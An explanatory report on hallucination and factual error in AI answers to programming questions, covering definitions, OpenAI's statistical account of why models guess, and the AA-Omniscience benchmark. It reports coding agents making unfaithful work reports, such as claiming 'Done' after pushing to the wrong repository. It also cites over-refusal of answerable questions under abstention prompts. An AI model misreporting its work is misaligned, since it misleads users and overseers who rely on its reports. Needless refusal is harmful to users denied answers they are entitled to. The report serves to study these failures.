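# Hallucination and factual error in AI answers to technical questions, and how deployers guard against them

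## What counts as a hallucination in a technical answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into chat assistants and into coding assistants, which write, explain, review or run code. Programmers ask them which library reads a certain file format, what an option does, or why a test fails. A wrong answer tends to look much like a right one, with the same tidy sample code and even tone. The usual name for many of these wrong answers is hallucination, a word researchers apply to anything from a made-up software package to a missing bracket.

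### How a model writes an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes what happens when someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The product combines the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), any earlier conversation, and the question. Software splits this input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists pass through the layers of the network, whose weights, or internal settings, were set during training and do not change during the conversation. The network then produces a probability for each possible next token. "Charles" should rank high here, and perhaps "The". The program picks the most probable token or one slightly less probable, adds it to the end of the input,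 and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

The model doesn't consult a reference work as it chooses each token. Its information about Darwin, Python's standard library, and the names of packages on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install code, is stored in its weights, which were set by training on an enormous quantity of text. When it writes an install command, it generates the package name the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, so a name that resembles real ones can get a high probability even if nobody has published a package under it. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't solve this, because that token may be wrong.

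A model can look things up only if the product gives it a way to do so. Jurafsky and Martin describe agents, which are models that can call other programs. The model generates a search command as text, the software around it runs the search and adds the result to the input, and the model continues predicting from there. Many current coding assistants work like this and can also run the code they write, so token prediction alone describes less of what a programmer encounters than it did a few years ago. But a search tool helps only when the model calls it, and even then the model is still predicting tokens, which are not guaranteed to agree with the page the search returned.

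A model can have something inside it resembling a sense of what it knows. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal computations of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information to answer. Features that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't know. When the researchers forced the familiarity features on, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same kind of error also happens without intervention, when a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person.

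An invented function in a well-known library looks like the same thing, because the library is familiar and the function is not. This is a guess, since Anthropic's examples were people and its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short inputs. OpenAI's 2025 analysis uses statistics to examine why training leaves models inclined to guess at all.

### Hallucination, factual error and code error

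A factual error is any false statement in an answer, whatever its cause. A hallucination is a plausible statement or piece of code that the model presents as if it were known, but that refers to something that does not exist or asserts something untrue. A code error is an ordinary bug in a program whose libraries, functions and method are all real.

Others draw the lines differently. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count any content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. Definitions vary even more for code. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, notes that the field has no universally accepted taxonomy, and describes a scheme that classes missing brackets and bad indentation as "syntactic hallucinations". This seems too broad, since people leave out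 brackets too, and the compiler reports the error at once. A definition that covers every bug would also obscure a difference between machine-written and handwritten code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that most categories of bug in machine-written code can also occur in handwritten code, and singled out hallucination as particularly relevant to machine-written code.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinated code as code that would work if the invented functions or arguments existed. It excludes syntax errors, comparing them to grammatical mistakes in a sentence, which break the rules of the language without misstating anything about the world.

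*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives the most practical test, developed for a benchmark of impossible programming requests. A program contains a hallucination if even a perfect debugger could not repair it without removing or replacing some of the libraries, functions or methods it refers to.

Quicksort sorts a list by picking one value, moving smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeating this on each side. If a program's loop for moving items stops one position too early, it never examines the last item and the output is wrong. This is a code error, because quicksort is a real algorithm and changing one boundary fixes the program. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, however, contains a hallucination. The name is plausible because torchtext is a real library for processing text, but the library has no such module, so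 the import will fail until someone replaces the reference.

The test leaves some borderline cases. A model may use a function that exists but does not suit the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading of it, and a hallucination if the model attributes to the function behaviour that it lacks. Code can also run correctly but carry a false description. One of their examples is a program said to implement "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring", an algorithm nobody has devised, in polynomial time (fast enough to stay practical as the numbers grow). A debugger may find nothing to repair in such a program, but the claim about it has to be removed, and they count that claim as a hallucination. This seems right, but it stretches the test, which for claims in prose becomes whether the thing described exists and behaves as described.

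### The forms that false technical answers take

Most false technical answers that a deployer will meet fit one of five descriptions.

- An invented package. A request named `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist on npm, and the model DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an install command, sample code and a security tip, as Dasu and colleagues record.
- An invented function or option. In the same experiments the model MiniMax-M3 wrote Java code that called `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, a method that Java's standard library does not have.
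- Outdated advice. A program calls `scipy.histogram`, which the maintainers of the SciPy library have since removed in favour of `numpy.histogram`; Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, use this change as an illustration.
- A false explanation of real code. A coding agent told its user that a tool named Fractor does not print "Fractor is done!" in a dry run (a trial that changes nothing), and the user produced a dry run with that very message, a case from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*.
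- A false report of work done. Another agent in the collection that Yang and colleagues studied reported "Done" after it had pushed its changes to the wrong repository, so that the pull request its user cared about had not moved.

These errors differ a good deal in how soon anyone notices them. Python usually stops at an invented name. According to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, a missing library raises a "module not found" error, a missing function an attribute or import error, and a non-existent parameter a type error. These failures are annoying but visible, though an invented package can go unnoticed once someone registers its name. Some invented functions are harder to spot by reading. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which covers code being moved from an old interface to a new one, separates names that exist nowhere from real methods called on the wrong kind of object. In the second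 case, a search of the documentation will find the method's name even though the call is wrong. To catch the error, a checker has to work out the object's class and read the documentation for that class.

Code based on outdated advice can run without errors. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrote working code and specified version 41.0.3 of the Python library `cryptography`, which installs cleanly but has seven publicly catalogued security flaws. Wang and colleagues ran ten models on 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. The versions chosen were 9 to 31 months older than each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The cutoff explains only part of the problem, because when a model picked a flawed version, the flaw had become public before the cutoff in 72% to 91% of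 cases, depending on the model. The models converged on the same few popular releases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bias in the training data.

A false report is harder still, because the agent has often done real work as well. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, one per session, and found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or failed to support it, so some of the unsupported claims may have been true. AI companies have begun to track the problem themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the documents Anthropic publishes alongside its Claude 5 models include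 a score for "false completion claims".

### Contradicting a document and contradicting the world

An answer can contradict the material supplied with the question, the facts, or both. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with examples about the Olympic Games. In one, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is factually correct but contradicts the document. In another, there is no document, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Games were the ones in Tokyo in 2021. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, although it was consistent with the model's training data.

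Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input, whereas factuality is judged against a reference outside the model. Under these definitions, outdated technical advice is a factual error but not a hallucination. For example, `scipy.histogram` was a real function, so a model that recommends it is repeating something that was once true. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, but software is easier to check than most subjects because registries and release notes keep a dated record. Someone can use these to tell whether a recommended function existed in an old release or the model made it up.

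A model can still get a technical answer wrong when the correct information is in its input. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all made after the training cutoffs of the 11 models they tested, and asked the models for code that used each changed function. When the input included only a short description of the change, about 75% of the answers reflected it, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Current models would probably do better, since the models tested were old or small even at the time (CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini among them).

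The distinction matters when choosing a check. A groundedness check automatically tests whether the supplied documents support an answer. It can catch an answer that departs from the documentation, but it will pass one that faithfully repeats a page three versions out of date. Catching that error requires comparing the answer with something outside the supplied documents: the package registry, the current release, or the result of running the code.

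### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer puts the model into a product or workflow, such as a firm that sells a coding assistant or a bank that connects one to its own code. The user asks the question and acts on the answer. One company can hold more than one role, as Anthropic does when it sells a coding assistant that runs on its own models.

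Other documents use these terms differently. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a firm that has an AI system developed and markets it under its own name is a "provider", while a "deployer" is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The seller of the coding assistant would therefore legally be a provider. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to instructions from "OpenAI, developers, and users", where "developers" are roughly the deployers described here.

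Only the developer can retrain the model, for instance to admit more often that it does not know. (A deployer that further trains a model with public weights is to that extent a developer.) The deployer can change the product around the model. It can choose which model to use, write the system prompt, add a search tool or a set of documents, check package names against a registry before the user sees them, and deny the agent permission to install anything. Some of these measures work better than others. Wang and colleagues found that plain-language safety instructions brought no meaningful improvement in version choices, whereas setting the permitted versions from an outside source substantially reduced exposure to known flaws.

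Users can't change the model and usually can't change the product, but they can check answers by opening the documentation, running the code, or looking at the pull request instead of the report about it. A user caught the false "Done" by noticing that the pull request still showed conflicts. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a false or unsupported claim after a user had challenged it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's running time.

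## OpenAI's 2025 analysis of why models guess

Models often guess when they could answer "I don't know", which leaves users and deployers with much more to check. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their group, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

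*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens its mathematical account of why models guess with this example. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, produces a "base model" that will state some falsehoods even if the corpus contains none. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, could teach it to abstain, but most of the tests developers use to judge their models give no credit for abstaining. A revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment on four newer models.

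### From classifying statements to writing them

The pretraining argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Someone who never writes a falsehood must in some sense be able to tell truths from falsehoods, so a model that is bad at telling them apart should also write some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality.

The analysis generously assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real corpora contain plenty, and models repeat them, but that would explain only the copied mistakes. The analysis then divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A base model gives every text a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is the chance that a text it generates is wrong.

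Now imagine a test made of single statements, each of which is either valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors, picked from E with equal chances. A language model can take this test without any extra training, because it already gives each item a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, its verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem and write err_iiv for the share of wrong verdicts. For any base model,

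err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's output has a probability above 1/|E| and how often the training text does.

In the proof, a wrong verdict is either an error that passes as valid or a valid text that fails. The factor of two comes from the errors that pass. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each appears with probability 1/(2|E|). An error passes only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

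The valid texts that fail come from the half of the test drawn from the training source, so doubling their share of the test gives the share of training text below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is the same to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be both valid and below the threshold, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one there has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is false, and adding it to the false output above the threshold gives the bound.

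Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. In this example, the birthdays appear nowhere in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability (leaving abstentions aside). Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model's probability of 1/365 is just below it, so every date is classified as an error. Half of the test consists of right dates, which are therefore misclassified, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound on the error rate is therefore at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

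The argument depends heavily on δ being small. δ is a weak measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would reduce the penalty, so a large δ would mean that training had missed an easy improvement. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because nearly all the model's output is one phrase that is rare in the training text, which puts its δ close to 1.

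The bound is useful because statisticians have studied classification for decades and know when it fails. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so models seldom misspell. Some errors come from using the wrong kind of model. Language models common in the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model would use only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It would give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both cases, and so be wrong at least half the time. With birthdays, no model can do better than guess, because there is no pattern to learn.

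### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, someone could in principle check the bound by counting. Suppose the training data mention people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of one-off mentions, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, is 20%. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The idea comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 analysis extends it to cover questions and abstentions.

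The model may have memorised those 200 people's birthdays perfectly, so the errors need not concern them. Their number matters because it can be used to estimate how many people the data missed. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, which is that the chance of the next item in a sample being new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. If a fifth of the mentions are of people who appear only once, about a fifth of further mentions would be of people absent from the training data. The model could abstain when asked about those people, but a base model imitates its training text, and an obituary gives a date without any remark that the date is hard to know.

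The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays and 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18%, less δ. With a million examples the N term alone is 12 points and the guarantee is weak. The floor is also close to the best that a calibrated model can manage. A program that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks random dates for the rest has an error rate of no more than about the singleton rate.

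The command-line options of little-known tools are a technical counterpart to birthdays. Suppose only one README file records that a tool sets its waiting time with an option named `--max-idle`. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of such options are one-offs, the singleton rate is again 20%. But programmers follow naming conventions, so a model may have only 20 plausible names to choose from, and `--timeout` is a far better guess than any single date. With 19 wrong names, the 2/|E| term subtracts more than 10 points, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of less than 10%. The theorem also assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be right, which is false here. So the guaranteed error rate is lower for options than for birthdays. The wrong answers are harder to spot, though, since `--timeout` looks right to anyone who has used other tools.

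Country capitals, at the other extreme, appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The same is presumably true of the most common functions in Python's standard library.

Like capitals, the titles of books and articles should appear many times in training data, since authors repeat them on web pages, CVs and preprint servers. Yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Invented package names may have the same cause, since widely used packages also appear in many files. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship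 the theorem describes between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

This matters to deployers because post-training only partly teaches models to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored limits this training.

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, giving it earns an average of 0.1 points, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Students have the same incentive to guess on a hard exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

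To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025. Nine scored answers as either right or wrong. One of these, SWE-bench, uses tests to check whether a model has fixed real software problems. A broken fix and an admission that the model could not solve the problem both score zero. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chats on a ten-point scale. Judging by its instructions, an admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4, and a fair answer with some invented facts might earn 5 or 6.

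OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The *Nature* version repeats the comparison, once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit. Each figure below is a share of all questions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
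|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Repeat, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's comparison, a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini two percentage points above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini got nearly three times as many questions wrong. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points, and its share of wrong answers rose by about 56.

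Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t). If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The preprint gives it as 2, a slip.) At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so answering pays. At exactly 75% it is worth nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary accuracy.

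With t = 0.5, the rule deducts 1 point per error, so OpenAI's SimpleQA figures work out to −4 points per hundred questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. With t = 0.75, the scores are −56 and −201, and a model that never answered would score higher than both. The comparison is slightly unfair because neither model was told about a penalty.

Exams such as the American SAT once used negative marking. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and to do this in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little influence while many accuracy tests reward guessing.

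### What the familiar-name circuit adds

These arguments are made without looking inside the model. Anthropic researchers examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the circuit that makes it decline to answer by default. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the technical account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and parts of it fit the statistical argument well. When they gave the model "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, without chat formatting, it answered "pickleball", the kind of guess one would expect from pretraining. In a chat, the model declined to answer, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to later training.

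The researchers also traced a hallucination that they had not induced. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. When they asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the model declined without any suppression.

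The circuit is a plausible mechanism for confident guessing, but it isn't evidence that test scores caused the guessing, because the experiments did not vary how Anthropic trained or selected the model. Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they replaced. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are its successes.

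### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination can be avoided, although several writers have argued otherwise and the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* seems to suggest the same. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their bound makes errors unavoidable only for a model that stays calibrated to its training text, and post-training can break that calibration.

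This is correct, but few people would pay for the program in the counterexample. A deployer wants to know how many useful answers it must give up to avoid the false ones. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

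In the *Nature* experiment, researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. According to the published scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20%, and its right answers from 37% to 34%. A deployer of a coding assistant might well accept fewer right answers in return for fewer wrong ones, but many errors remain.

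Some sceptics reject the whole framing. InfoQ (2025) cites Rebecca Parsons of the software consultancy ThoughtWorks, who says everything a language model produces is a hallucination and people merely find some of it useful. This is a fair description of the mechanism, since a model generates true and false sentences in the same way, but it doesn't help someone decide which install command to run. InfoQ also cites the AI critic Gary Marcus, who holds that models understand their own output too superficially to check it. The consistency check is evidence against the strong version of this claim, because comparing GPT-5's answers with each other removed about two thirds of the errors without an outside source.

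OpenAI adds in its post that abstaining doesn't require a large model. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas one with some knowledge has to estimate how far that knowledge extends. Coding assistants are nearly always in the second position. They were trained on a great deal of text about most popular libraries, and have to estimate whether it covered the function the user needs.

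### Reasoning errors and missing context

The classification bound formally covers reasoning errors, because the set E can contain any mistake, from wrong sums to broken loops. The singleton argument doesn't cover them, because an error such as a loop that stops one position early isn't an obscure fact missing from the training data, and counting facts mentioned only once wouldn't predict it.

Kalai and colleagues attribute many such mistakes, including errors in counting letters, to a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. Spelling helps because the model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any practical computation, and the only good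 answer is to abstain.

Current coding assistants reason at length, search documentation and run code, so the pretraining bound is a weaker guide to their behaviour than to a base model's. Kalai and colleagues argue that their point about grading still applies to every system, because right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess when a search turns up nothing conclusive. This seems right, though a coding agent that can run a tool's help command has less need to guess.

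Software also fits awkwardly into a fixed division between valid statements and errors. Whether `scipy.histogram` exists depends on the user's SciPy release, which the user may not mention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out errors that depend on context beyond the question and the response. They also count a long answer with one false statement as an error, just like an answer with ten, which matters for a 300-line program but not for a single birthday.

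### Whether different scoring would be enough

The *Nature* experiment tested the scoring proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four scored lower on plain accuracy with the consistency check than without it, because abstentions earned nothing. When the questions stated the scoring rule, all four scored higher with the check at every penalty the researchers tried, from 0 to 9. With a stated penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The result at zero penalty is weaker evidence for the check, because abstaining has no benefit at that setting and the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers.

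This is good evidence that stating penalties would reward developers for adopting such a check. It is not evidence that models would learn to guess less, because nobody trained a model under the new rule. Telling existing models about the penalty had a limited effect. They abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but at penalties of 3 and 9 every model scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question. A later paper on open models, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), takes its title from this difference between abstaining more often and abstaining at the right point.

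The claim about causes is also less secure than the mathematics. Vempala called it "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the research, and the later experiment did not test whether leaderboards keep models guessing. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers choose their data, methods and models by these scores, which is plausible. It is also convenient for a developer, because it places much of the responsibility on tests that the whole field shares, and three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Accuracy scores may discourage abstention, but they evidently don't prevent it, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

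Some evaluations have started to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the AA-Omniscience test. They concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when given one might still guess when a programmer just asks a question.

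A deployer can add such an instruction to the system prompt without waiting for new benchmarks, but may lose some good answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 questions, some of which the models should have declined. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered a question they should have declined, but they also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models were old by then, so the 10% may not carry over to a current coding assistant. A deployer would have to measure both kinds of mistake on its own users' questions.

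## The AA-Omniscience test of whether models admit ignorance

AA-Omniscience is a set of difficult factual questions that tests how much a model knows and whether it admits what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released it in November 2025 and replaced it with version 1.1 in October 2026. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, the kind of scoring OpenAI's 2025 analysis of guessing called for. Deployers can use the results to see how often a model guesses, but they can easily mistake the published hallucination rate for the share of answers that are wrong.

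### The questions and the grading

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group covering science, engineering and mathematics. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a program based on GPT-5 took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources and turned each into a question with one short answer. It tried the questions on models from several companies so that the final set would be hard enough, and rewrote or dropped unclear ones. One draft question referred to the error "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone looking at the source page, so the program rewrote it to ask which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on `super.prop`.

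Other software questions ask which NumPy release first let a certain function accept an empty list, or which command-line option is equivalent to a Python environment variable. Most programmers would look these up, but the model can't because the test gives it no documents or tools. It is told to reply with just the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer.

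A second model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the reply counts as not attempted.

The marking is strict about version numbers, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is NumPy 1.5.0. Few programmers would call that a hallucination, so some of the recorded errors are just imprecise answers. The marking is more lenient towards hedged guesses. In one of the grader's worked examples, a reply contains an admission of not knowing who devised a thought experiment, followed by two suggested names. It counts as not attempted, although a hurried reader might still take away the wrong name.

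Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also breaks the software-engineering results down by programming language, which is useful to a team that works mainly in one. The chart colours each model by where its score falls between the worst and best for that language. The colours show only relative performance, so the best model for a language could still make many errors.

### Three measures and one common misreading

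Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, called the Omniscience Index in version 1, runs from −100 to 100. Each error subtracts one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

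The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among those that were not correct, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of all answers are wrong. A model that gets 80 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 70% gives 14 wrong answers, which is 70% of the remaining 20. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly described Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% as a share of all answers. That is impossible, since the model answered 54% of the questions correctly.

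The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is more useful to a deployer. It equals the accuracy minus the net score, or the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. Missing figures in the table are calculated from the published ones, so the last column is approximate.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 questions |
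|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 26% | −6 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 88% | 13 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 67 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 1.1 | about 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.2's rate of 57% is much higher than Haiku 4.5's 26%, but it comes from 12 errors among only 21 answers that were not correct. The rate can rise when a model improves. If Fable learned the answers to the nine or so questions that it now leaves unanswered or answers only in part, it would get 88 right and still get 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%.

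A very low rate isn't necessarily impressive either. The third-lowest in version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a small model that knows very little. A model that declined every question would have a rate and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

### Knowing more and guessing less

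The first results showed that accuracy and abstention are separate abilities. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude Haiku 4.5, but its net score was lower because it guessed at most of the rest. Among models with public weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues also found that a high score on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' composite of many tests, didn't reliably predict high accuracy or a low hallucination rate.

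Newer models can also guess more than older ones. Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index when it came out in 2026, but according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model's. Deployers who upgrade to a more capable model can't assume it will admit ignorance as often as the old one.

### From late 2025 to November 2026

At the test's launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, with Claude Opus 4.1 first at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first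 with a net score of 44, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

All these results come from version 1, so the rise in the top score from 5 to 44 within a year is a real improvement. The comparison is slightly inexact because the company changed the grading model during that time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the last change came in August, alongside updates to other tests, and that together these changes moved most models by less than a point on the Intelligence Index.

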